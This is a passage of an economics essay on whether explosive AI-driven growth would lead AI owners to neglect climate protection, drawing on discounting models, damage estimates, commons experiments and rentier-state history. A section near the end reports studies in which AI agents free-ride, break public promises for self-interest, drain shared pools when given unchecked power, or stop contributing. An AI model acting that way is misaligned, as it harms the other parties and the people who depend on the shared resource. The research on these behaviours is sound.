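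The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the social cost of carbon. Suppose that one more tonne of carbon dioxide reduces output by a tiny share, d, in every future year. The yearly damage then grows at rate g, and people discount it at ρ + ηg. If output today is Y, the total present value is

social cost of carbon = dY / (ρ + (η − 1)g)

With ρ at 1% and η at 1.5, this equals 50 times the current yearly damage when growth is 2%, and about 9 times when growth is 20%. A sudden jump to fast growth would therefore cut the social cost of carbon by more than four-fifths. But the social cost would then rise with output, by 20% a year, and overtake the figure for the slow-growing economy in about ten years. On these assumptions, fast growth postpones the reason to pay by about a decade. The delay is still harmful, because carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air.

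Growth of 20% also may not last. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) applies the Ramsey rule to an economy that runs into physical limits, where the discount rate falls over time. If growth were 20% for ten years and 2% for the next forty, the fixed loss of $1 trillion would count as about $14 billion. That is a tenth of what it would count as under steady 2% growth, but ten thousand times as much as under fifty years of 20% growth.

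Another difficulty is that "economic growth" is not one thing, an objection that Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises in a related debate. AI might make software and machinery thousands of times more plentiful without adding any coastline or cool summer nights. People would pay more for those as everything else became cheap, so the dollar value of losing them would rise. This favours the right-hand column of the table for much of the harm people care about, though perhaps not for harm to machines.

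### Whose growth sets the rate

People who expect to be much richer next year would rather spend now than lend at 5%. With the values of ρ and η above, an owner whose consumption grew by 20% a year would lend only at 31% or more. Owners would hold nearly all the spare money in an AI-dominated economy, so they would set the market rate. People on a small, fixed allowance would be willing to save at any rate above 1%, but would have nothing to save. If a finance ministry used the market return on investment to decide whether a sea wall was worth building, it would be applying the owners' rate to damage that fell on people who were not getting richer.

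A government could avoid this by averaging over its citizens. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) explains that if people discount at different rates, the group's rate approaches the lowest of them as the horizon lengthens. The economist Martin Weitzman used this reasoning in 1998 to argue that governments should discount the far future at the lowest possible rate.

Suppose one person in ten owns AI and discounts at 31%, while the other nine discount at 1%. If the government counts everyone equally, the trillion-dollar loss is worth $547 billion today, the same as if everyone discounted at 1.2%. If it weights people by wealth, and the owners hold 99% of the wealth, the loss is worth about $6 billion. Which figure a government used would depend on whether states lose their reason to serve citizens, as step 3 claims.

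Markets currently show no sign that investors expect 20% growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to speed up growth or to kill everyone, because either prospect weakens the motive to save. These rates have risen, and by August 2026 they were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies, as Robertson (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*.

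AI seems to explain only a small part of the recent rise in long-term American yields. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through hopes of higher productivity, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They put the ten-year yield after inflation at around 2.9%. With ρ at 1% and η at 1.5, that fits consumption growth of only 1.3% a year. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits and doubts that AI matters even that much, because yields hardly moved when investors sold AI shares in early November.

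News of AI progress may lower safe interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields before and after thirty releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

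In the simplest model, this means investors came to expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or came to see an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that fit the scenario better. AI might enrich owners of risky assets and leave buyers of safe bonds worse off, so those buyers save more even though the economy as a whole is growing faster. Or the gains might go to wealthy households that save most of their income and want somewhere safe to put it. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

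*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how ordinary households could set asset prices. Chen supplied the outline, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. In the model, founders and early investors hold AI companies' most valuable shares, which nobody else can buy, and ordinary households trade the public ones. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but also halves the households' share, so their consumption falls by a quarter. Fear of that event makes households pay more for any asset that would still pay out after it, which lowers the asset's return.

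Market rates could therefore follow either owners or ordinary households, depending on who still has money to invest. Households have savings today and would probably keep some for much of the transition. By the end of the scenario they would have almost none, so the owners' growth would matter more.

Low bond yields would not necessarily make owners more patient. A company choosing between carbon removal and another data centre would weigh the cost of removal against the return on the data centre, which could stay high while bond yields fell. Governments would benefit instead, because they could borrow cheaply to protect the climate if they wanted to.

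Ayoki (2025), in *Artificially created scarcity*, makes the opposite claim, that AI should push the social discount rate to zero. Ayoki adds a term to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg − Ω

Ω (omega) is the value of using AI to complete long-term projects, such as carbon removal, sooner. Ayoki estimates that by 2040 Ω will equal ρ + ηg, which leaves a rate of about 0.07%. If AI spreads more slowly, the rate settles at 1.1%.

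The result comes from the size of Ω, and the Ramsey rule gives no reason to subtract it. If AI lets engineers finish a project ten years earlier, the gain belongs among the benefits of that project. A government that also lowered the discount rate would count the gain twice, and would apply the lower rate to projects that AI did nothing to speed up. Ayoki does suggest a useful test: yields on fifty-year inflation-linked bonds should fall towards the model's rate. The ten-year yield of 2.9% offers little support for this, though it is for a different maturity. Even if zero were the right rate for society, a private owner would have no reason to use it.

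### Damage that passes through human labour

How much owners would lose also depends on how much damage climate change does, and estimates of that damage have changed repeatedly in the past year. One of the most widely reported came from Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who estimated in *Nature* in April 2024 that the damage would cost about $38 trillion a year by mid-century. After two critiques of their data and methods, they retracted the paper in December 2025 because the necessary changes were too large for a correction, Retraction Watch reported.

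The problems included economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999, which strongly influenced the results. The revised analysis lowers the expected loss of world income from 19% to 17% (Associated Press, *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income*, 2025). It also lowers the chance that damage by mid-century will cost more than building resilience, from 99% to 91%. It still found the heaviest losses in regions with low incomes and low past emissions, and the researchers planned to submit it for peer review (Potsdam Institute, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). The retraction mattered outside universities because a network of central banks had just used the study to update its climate scenarios (EDHEC Climate Institute, *Climate economics isn’t broken*).

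A dispute over the cost of heat waves followed in 2026. Callahan and Mankin had estimated in 2022 that heat waves made worse by human activity had cost the world between $5 trillion and $29 trillion. In 2025 they attributed $28 trillion of losses to 111 fossil fuel companies. Pielke (2026), in *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, reports major errors in both papers and calls for their retraction. He builds on statisticians Abraham Wyner and Ryan Brill's published reanalysis of the 2022 paper.

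Other recent work raises the damage estimates. Most projections apply the average yearly warming to every day of the year, although some seasons warm more than others. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, corrects for this with data from 1,659 regions. It finds that mid-century growth falls by a further 0.052 percentage points a year, which adds about 16% to the damage. The likely range is wide, from 0.015 to 0.088 points, but entirely above zero.

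Studies of this kind compare economic output with temperature. They can show that output falls in hot years, but they do not separate the effect of tired workers from that of failed harvests and broken machinery. Other researchers estimate the effect on workers directly, starting from how heat affects the body. Builders and farm workers have to slow down or rest to cool off, so they produce less. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimated in its 2025 report that the world lost about 640 billion potential hours of work to heat in 2024, worth $1.09 trillion, or close to 1% of world output.

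Automation would shrink this part of the measured damage even if people were exposed to just as much heat. Suppose human work accounts for 60% of output and heat reduces what people produce by 5%, so the economy loses 3% of its output. If machines take over until human work accounts for only 5% of output, the same heat reduces output by 0.25%. Measured damage has fallen by more than nine-tenths, although the people still working suffer as much as before. The figure also leaves out any harm heat does to people who have lost their jobs.

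Estimates that include deaths capture more of the harm, but they often value a death by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. That amount depends on income, so the deaths of people living on a small allowance would count for little compared with the output of an automated economy. A company or state using these estimates could conclude that climate change had become a minor problem even as more people died from it.

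Fast growth could also protect machines by keeping most of them new. In an economy that doubles every four years, half of the equipment is less than four years old and three-quarters is less than eight. Such an economy could move away from a flooding coast just by building its next factories elsewhere, long before the sea reached the old ones, whereas families cannot abandon their homes so easily.

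However, heat would probably keep reducing output through its effects on workers until late in the process of automation. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior office staff first, and most office staff already work indoors. Building, farming and delivery expose people to far more heat, and automating them requires robots that can work in fields and on building sites. An economy could therefore replace most of its clerks and, for some years, still lose a lot of output when heat forced its outdoor workers to rest.

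Machines would also remain exposed to the extreme weather to which Bilal and Känzig attribute much of the damage. Nobody has estimated a damage function, which relates warming to lost output, for an economy without workers. Today's functions are based on economies with human workers, so an AI owner cannot use them to judge how much they would lose from warming.

### Energy use large enough to heat the planet

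Fast growth can also make the physical problem larger. If output grows by 20% a year, emissions per dollar of output have to fall by about 17% a year just to keep total emissions constant. Emissions per dollar have fallen by around 2% a year in recent decades.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) expects that growth driven by human-level AI could raise energy use far faster than current forecasts for rich countries allow. Each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, so he warns of a "climate hellscape" if polluters do not pay for the damage. O'Neill and colleagues, who favour moving rich economies away from the pursuit of growth, add that efficiency will not solve the problem. When a factory uses less energy for each product, it usually makes more products, and they expect this rebound to outweigh any savings in an explosively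 growing economy.

The rebound argument holds for an economy that burns fossil fuels, but it does not show that emissions must rise with output. A factory that runs entirely on clean power emits no carbon dioxide from its energy use, however much it produces. Its energy still ends up as heat, and at a large enough scale that heat alone would change the climate.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Nearly all of it becomes heat after it has turned a wheel or run a chip. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, it amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is too little to matter for the global climate. A hundredfold increase from sources other than the sun would give

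2,000 trillion watts / 510 trillion square metres ≈ 3.9 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has almost the same effect, because it traps about 4 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that a doubling would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C.

The source of the energy matters because solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, while coal, gas and nuclear power release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Korinek hopes AI will speed up the development of nuclear fusion, which would solve the carbon dioxide problem, but fusion plants producing 2,000 terawatts would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

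If energy use grew by 2% a year, a hundredfold increase would take more than 230 years. At 20% it would take 25. Greater efficiency would delay it: if output grew by 20% a year while the energy needed per dollar fell by 10%, the increase would take about 60 years. But output may be able to grow with much less energy than that, since people and companies may come to value better designs and services over more steel. The hundredfold figure illustrates scale, and is relevant this century only under the highest growth forecasts.

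Solar power would avoid most of the heat, but it needs land. A good panel would average about 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so supplying 2,000 terawatts would take about 50 million square kilometres of panels, or a third of the world's land. People would then face something like Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which machines outbid farmers for fields. Panels in space would spare the land, but any power they sent down to Earth would end up as extra heat.

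Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat stops warming the planet soon after the machines shut down, because the heat escapes into space and leaves no long-lived gas behind. But carbon removal would not reduce waste heat, and the free-rider problem would be the same.

### When protection becomes cheap

A much richer economy with better technology might solve the problem even if its owners cared very little about the climate. Owners buy the cheapest power they can find, so if AI made solar panels and batteries cheaper than coal and gas everywhere, emissions from energy would fall without anyone intending it. Step 2 would still be true in a sense, because nobody would be paying to protect the climate, but it would no longer lead to step 5.

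AI's estimated help over the next decade is useful but modest compared with that hope. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency calculated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy-related total. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in power, food and road transport. It put emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, which would leave a net saving.

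The larger figure is about a tenth of the world's present emissions, but it would be achieved only if governments and companies chose to use AI for these purposes. O'Neill and colleagues point to a wider weakness in this research. More than 80% of studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, but most look at particular applications and leave out the effect of faster growth on total consumption.

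These studies assume something like today's AI and ordinary growth. A later, more capable AI could do much more, and Korinek expects it to help with cleaner products and industrial processes as well as energy. No published estimate covers both the extra emissions from explosive growth and the reductions from the technology it would bring, so the net effect is unknown.

Cheap clean power would stop new emissions, but somebody would still have to pay to remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. If removal cost $100 a tonne, removing 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly what the world now emits, would cost $4 trillion a year. That is more than 3% of world output today, but would be about 0.03% in an economy a hundred times larger. Chen makes a similar point about income support, arguing that after explosive growth even very wasteful transfers from AI owners to everyone else would be affordable.

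The cost of removing carbon dioxide shrinks in this way only if the amount to remove stays the same. If emissions also rose a hundredfold, removing them would take the same share of output as before. That share therefore depends largely on whether clean energy becomes cheap before or after the period of fastest growth.

A larger economy could also raise the amount each owner would willingly pay. On Nordhaus's central estimate, an owner who bore a tenth of the damage would pay only $2.40 to avoid a tonne of emissions. If the economy were a hundred times larger and still growing by 20% a year, and damage had grown in proportion to output, the same owner would pay about $44 by the formula above. That would cover carbon removal at $40 a tonne without any agreement with other owners. If damage to machines did not grow with output, the owner's limit would stay low, and the owner would pay for removal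 only if its price fell a lot.

### Richer people and safety

In some growth models, people have a stronger motive to pay for safety as they get richer. The economist Charles Jones has developed this argument in work on health, dangerous technology and AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, but an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way. If η is above 1, the amount they will pay for safety therefore grows faster than their income.

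With η at 1.5, a person who becomes 100 times richer will pay roughly 1,000 times as much to avoid a given risk of death, or ten times as large a share of their income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this idea to whole societies in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Faster growth may bring dangerous technologies sooner, but it also makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so it can lower the total risk.

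A high η therefore affects losses of money and risks to life differently. In the discounting example, it made a future loss of money matter very little to an owner who was growing richer. For a future risk to the owner's life, growth cancels out, because the dollar value of staying alive rises about as fast as ηg reduces the value of a future dollar. The owner then discounts the risk only by ρ, the 1% for impatience. A rational owner could ignore a trillion-dollar loss in fifty years and still pay a great deal now to avoid being killed then.

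*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how strongly conclusions depend on the same parameter. A planner in the model chooses whether to build transformative AI despite a risk of catastrophe. The planner builds it in most of the cases considered when the parameter is 0.7, but refuses when the parameter is 2. Economists disagree on the right value, and reasonable choices fall on both sides of 1.

These models give less reason for optimism about climate change than they seem to. They usually describe a single decision-maker or a population of identical people, so whoever pays for safety also benefits from it, and nobody can leave the paying to others. AI owners would have to decide separately, and they could protect their own lives for far less money by living in cooled houses on safe ground than by stopping climate change.

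The argument would apply fully only to a danger that owners could not escape by moving or building defences. Warming severe enough to end organised farming or bring down the machine economy might be such a danger, and owners would then have good reason to pay early to prevent it. A rise of 3°C would kill many people who could not afford protection, but an owner in a cool region could reasonably expect to survive it.

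## Laboratory experiments: unequal groups, future generations and AI players

Economic models usually assume that owners work out what climate change would cost them and act accordingly. To see what people actually do, experimenters pay them to play small games that resemble the climate problem, and researchers now run such games with AI players too. Groups often fail to protect something even when every member would gain from protecting it. Among human players, the most effective remedy has been a majority vote that binds everyone, a kind of leverage that ordinary people will lose according to step 4.

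### A shared target and a shared risk

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game as a small model of dangerous climate change. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account and then sees what the others gave. If the account reaches €120, players keep the money they have left. If it falls short, they lose all that money with a probability they know in advance.

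An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. At a 90% risk of loss, a player who gives nothing in a group that misses the target keeps €4 on average, so an equal split is far better for everyone. At a 10% risk, that player keeps €36 on average and has no reason to pay. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

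The failures at 90% support a weaker version of step 2, in which owners leave the climate unprotected because each doubts that the others will pay, even though a joint effort would benefit them all. The result at 10% suggests how owners would behave once they had made themselves and their factories safe, whatever the risk to everyone else.

Cooperation is easier in this game than in reality, because the players know exactly how much money is enough. When a group is €2 short, one player's €2 protects everyone's savings. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that fear of a dangerous threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players were unsure how bad crossing it would be. But cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. No single contribution was then likely to decide the outcome, so players again had a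 financial incentive to free ride. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off the worst damage, so AI owners would face the harder version of the game.

### When some players are richer

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. After those rounds, the poor players had €28 left and the rich ones had €40. The account held €36 in every group by then, and the risk of loss was 50%. In half of the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to give.

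| Version of the game | Groups that reached the target, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Equal wealth, no pledges | 5 |
| Unequal wealth, no pledges | 2 |
| Equal wealth, pledges | 7 |
| Unequal wealth, pledges | 6 |

With only ten groups in each row, luck could explain part of the pattern. A drop from 5 successful groups to 2 or fewer would happen by chance about one time in six. The difference in how rich players behaved is clearer. In the successful unequal groups, the rich made up the gap, so that rich and poor had each given about €20 by the end. In the failing groups, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor gave €18.17, including the €12 that the computer had taken. The poor were not willing to make up for what the rich held back.

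In the first round of free choice, rich players also gave more in groups that later succeeded (€3.17 on average) than in groups that failed (€2.06). Pledges probably helped because players mostly kept them. In the unequal groups, players promised a total of €32.60 for the last three rounds and gave €31.80. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

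The inequality in this experiment was too mild for the result to contradict the theory of voluntary giving, in which inequality helps because the richest person pays. The three rich players could have reached the target alone only by giving the maximum in every round, which would have left each of them with €12. Each could expect €20 by giving nothing and taking the risk, so paying was in their interest only if the poor paid too. The experiment had no player comparable to someone who owned 90% of the economy, who could pay alone and still come out ahead. It therefore supports step 2 for a world of many moderately rich owners but does not test the case of one dominant owner. Tavoni and colleagues similarly note that greater inequality might make the rich more motivated to contribute and the poor less so.

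### Leaving something for the next group

Players in these games were protecting their own money and learned the result the same day. In a later experiment, Milinski's team found that people cooperated less when the reward was several weeks away. They cooperated even less when the reward was a benefit to future generations instead of money, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*.

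In the intergenerational goods game, players gain nothing for themselves by conserving the shared pool. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), formed groups of five, called generations, and gave the first a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled and passed to another five people. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow, so a game lasted five generations on average.

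A selfish player takes 20 units, because restraint benefits only people who come later and can't reciprocate. But the group as a whole does far better over time if everyone takes 10. A pool that always refills yields 250 units on average over the whole game, while one that the first generation empties yields 100.

Hauser and colleagues recruited American residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Players received $0.50 for taking part and could earn up to $1 more in the game. Each version began with 20 pools.

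When players chose for themselves, 68% took 10 units or fewer, but the pools still ran out quickly because a minority of players in most groups emptied them. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four had a full pool to pass on. Two pools were full for the third generation and none for the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then introduced a vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, the middle proposal when the five are put in order. If three people proposed 10 and two proposed 20, all five got 10. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

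A simplified calculation shows why the vote made so much difference. Suppose every player wants either 10 units or 20, and 68% want 10. Without a vote, the pool refills only if all five players want 10, which has a chance of 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With a vote, three players are enough, so the chance rises to about 81% even if nobody changes their mind.

But people did change their minds. Under the vote, 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, probably because they no longer had to worry that somebody else would take 20 and waste their sacrifice. In the simplified calculation, that raises the chance of a refill to almost 99%. The improvement compounds over generations. A pool with an 81% chance of a refill in each generation has only a 35% chance of surviving five in a row, compared with 93% at the higher figure.

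In the version closest to the scenario, the vote bound only three of the five players. Those three had to accept the median of their own proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without knowing the result. If the three voters settled on 10 units each, the other two could take only 20 between them without collapsing the pool, so one person taking 20 was usually enough to collapse it. The table gives the share of generations that left a full pool behind, counting any generation that inherited an empty pool as a failure.

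| Who the vote bound | Generations that left a full pool |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% |
| Three of the five players | 32% |
| All five players | 100% |

When the vote bound only three of the five players, 70% of the first generations left a full pool, but the losses built up over later generations. To estimate the long-run effect, Hauser and colleagues simulated 10,000 pools, drawing at random from their players' real decisions. After 15 generations, 1.5% of the pools were still full under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. Full voting still worked in four versions of the experiment that made restraint more expensive or a next generation less likely, with between 71% and 94% of generations leaving a full pool.

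This is the best experimental evidence for step 4. A majority willing to make sacrifices for the future achieved little once two players were outside its control. In an AI-dominated economy, owners who could move their data centres abroad or ignore a carbon law would be in the same position as those two players. They would also have far more power, since nobody in the game could take more than 20 units. If one player had been able to take 51, the other four could not have saved the pool even by taking nothing.

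But owners might not behave like the selfish minority, because a large owner would suffer some of the damage from a hotter climate, whereas the free players gained nothing from restraint. Most players also held back for the sake of strangers. If one player chosen at random had decided for the whole group, the pool would have refilled about 68% of the time, far more often than when five people chose separately. A single ruler might therefore protect a shared resource better than several independent owners, although five such rulers in a row would all protect it only about 15% of the time.

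The small stakes limit what the experiment can show about step 2. Holding back cost a player about 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which online players with such stakes were about as generous as laboratory players with stakes around ten times higher, so the exact amount may not matter much. But nobody has run the game with a fortune at stake, and people who give up 50 cents for strangers might not give up 2% of their income every year for forty years. AI owners would also be unrepresentative of the public, because they would have won a fierce commercial competition, which may favour people who take 20.

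The experiment provides little evidence about step 5, the claim that the loss becomes permanent. Under its rules, an empty pool stayed empty, and players could not punish anyone, change the rules or repair the damage. Hauser and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory and found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, even after allowing for wealth, corruption and several other differences. They call this evidence preliminary because a correlation cannot show that democracy caused the better policies.

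### AI agents as players

AI agents would probably make many of the daily decisions about energy and pollution in an AI-dominated economy, so it matters how they treat shared resources. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues released an early test of this, GovSim, in 2024. The agents play fishermen who decide how much to catch each month and then discuss it, for up to twelve months or until the fish run out (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Most groups failed to preserve the fish (*Draining the Energy Commons*, 2026), but the models tested are now long out of date.

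A year later, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that some more sophisticated models cooperated less. They had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to give to a common project. The software multiplied the total by 1.6 and shared it equally, so when all seven belonged to the same project, each token given returned about 0.23 tokens to the giver. Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

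Llama 3.3, a model that answers directly, gave 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in a similar experiment. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and o1-preview averaged 9.2, though o1-preview played only one game because of the cost. o1-mini's written reasoning included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

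More recent results suggest that the agents' instructions matter more than whether they reason. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to each maximise their own points in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. All the newer models almost always chose selfishly, with or without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. On average, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation.

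The same selfish models cooperated when they could make binding agreements. They achieved 80% of the possible gain when they could propose contracts, vote on them and sign the winner, compared with 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partners. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition in which the models that earned most gradually replaced the others. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% with contracts and fell to about 2% without any such arrangement. This is some evidence that AI could help owners overcome free riding, but the software enforced every contract automatically. Owners in different countries would need a court or another authority that they all obeyed.

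Unenforced promises may be less reliable between AI agents than they were between the students in Magdeburg. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest. The agents in its games were told to maximise their own payouts, an instruction that human players rarely receive so bluntly.

Huynh and colleagues ran Milinski's game with AI players, which makes their study the most direct comparison with people. They tested five fairly cheap models, of the kind companies might deploy in large numbers, in 3,950 games. With no stated goal, four of the five gave about €20 worth of their units at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving could help nobody. Human groups had responded to the risk, but most of the models seemed to contribute an equal share by default.

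Some of that habit disappeared when the agents were told that only their own final cash mattered. The table gives the average amount each agent contributed out of 40 units. An equal share of the target is 20.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, own cash only | 10% risk, own cash only | 90% risk, own cash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
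| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At a 90% risk, four of the five models paid at least an equal share despite selfish instructions. This was sensible because each of them would probably lose everything if the group failed. Selfish agents may therefore pay for a shared good when the danger to their own side is large and the target is clear, as economic theory also predicts for owners.

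One unreliable agent could still make a group fail. Qwen3-235B usually contributed for nine rounds and then stopped, which left its groups just short of the target. Groups made up only of Gemini agents never failed, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Agents that gave more than their share, such as Grok, wasted money but could cover for one that stopped contributing.

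Competition between owners might make such failures more common. In any single game, whoever gives least ends up with more money than the others, even if the whole group does badly. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that tended to copy whichever model earned more. Qwen spread, and at a 90% risk 47% of groups reached the target, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of thirty, which mixed across many groups, copying instead favoured Gemini, which gave an equal share. By analogy, a few owners who judged their AI agents by whether they beat the nearest rival would probably end up with agents that hold back contributions.

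### Rulers and lawmakers among AI agents

The scenario involves unequal power as well as unequal money. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four AI agents a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left in it doubled after each round, up to the original amount. In one version, all four agents had equal power. In another, a "boss" chose after seeing what the others took, but was under the same limit on taking. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained.

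Groups of GPT-5 agents kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run with equals or a boss, but in no run with a king. Across six models, groups survived in an average of 90% of runs with equals, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. GPT-4o was an exception. Its kings took little until the last round, and all its groups survived.

Most of the kings did not even serve their own interests. In the GPT-5 games with a king, all four agents together earned 185 on average, while each agent in the equal groups earned about 231. A king would have earned more by behaving like an equal, but these agents took the money early and destroyed the source of their future income. Borah ran each version only five times per model, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so newer agents may be more far-sighted. Still, an agent in charge may fail to protect something even when it has a strong reason to.

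In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents make binding laws for a shared fishery. Five agents proposed laws as short computer programs, tested them and enacted those that won a majority. When there were enough fish for everyone, 75% of communities with lawmaking lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When there were too few fish to feed five agents, lawmaking made almost no difference, and only 2.5% of communities survived intact.

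The agents often proposed saving the group by removing a member to reduce the catch, but such laws passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed. In a controlled test, the same removal law passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent and 55% if the removal would happen only in a future crisis.

Binding votes worked perfectly in Hauser's game, where every player gave up the same amount. Climate policy is often closer to Rehm's fishery, because closing a coal mine hurts the miners much more than anyone else. Rehm's agents did better when they had money to share. With a reserve of 100 units in the common treasury, 27.5% of the communities with too few fish survived without anyone starving, nearly all of them by supporting poorer members instead of expelling them. Under step 4, ordinary people would have neither such a reserve nor the power to bind the owners.

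## History: states that live on oil and other resource income

No state lives on AI profits yet, but several have lived on oil for half a century. They are the nearest historical comparison for step 3, the claim that states living on AI profits lose their reason to serve their citizens. Their history supports the narrower claim that, since about 1980, oil income seems to have helped some autocrats stay in power, but on average it has not turned existing democracies into dictatorships. There is less evidence that such states neglect slow, shared problems, and it is harder to interpret.

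### How oil income changes what a government needs

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that a government with enough oil money does not depend on its citizens and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states where the money comes from foreigners and goes directly to the state, and where only a few people are involved in earning it.

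The argument reverses a familiar account of European history, in which kings needed taxes and taxpayers demanded a say in return. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year, and a third of its taxpayers refuse to pay. If it raises $9 billion from taxes, it loses $3 billion and has to negotiate. If it raises $900 million from taxes and the rest from oil, it loses $300 million, or 3% of its budget, and can wait for the protest to end.

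*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes other ways oil might protect a government. The government can spend oil money on patronage to reduce the demand for change, or on police and soldiers to suppress it. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy. This last explanation applies poorly to AI, which would reach many countries whose people are already educated and used to voting.

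Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as their example of governments that have become more independent of their citizens, and expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Drago and Laine compare AI with coal and oil because it takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies and states are likely to control it. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, since it could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to employ.

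Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation led to democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not demand democracy. If Waterbury is right, a state that stopped taxing its people would remove one cause of unrest but little of the pressure on it to be accountable.

### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

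Most early research on rentier states consisted of case studies from the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian with or without oil. Ross instead compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic. Later research narrowed this finding to oil. Ross (2013) reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

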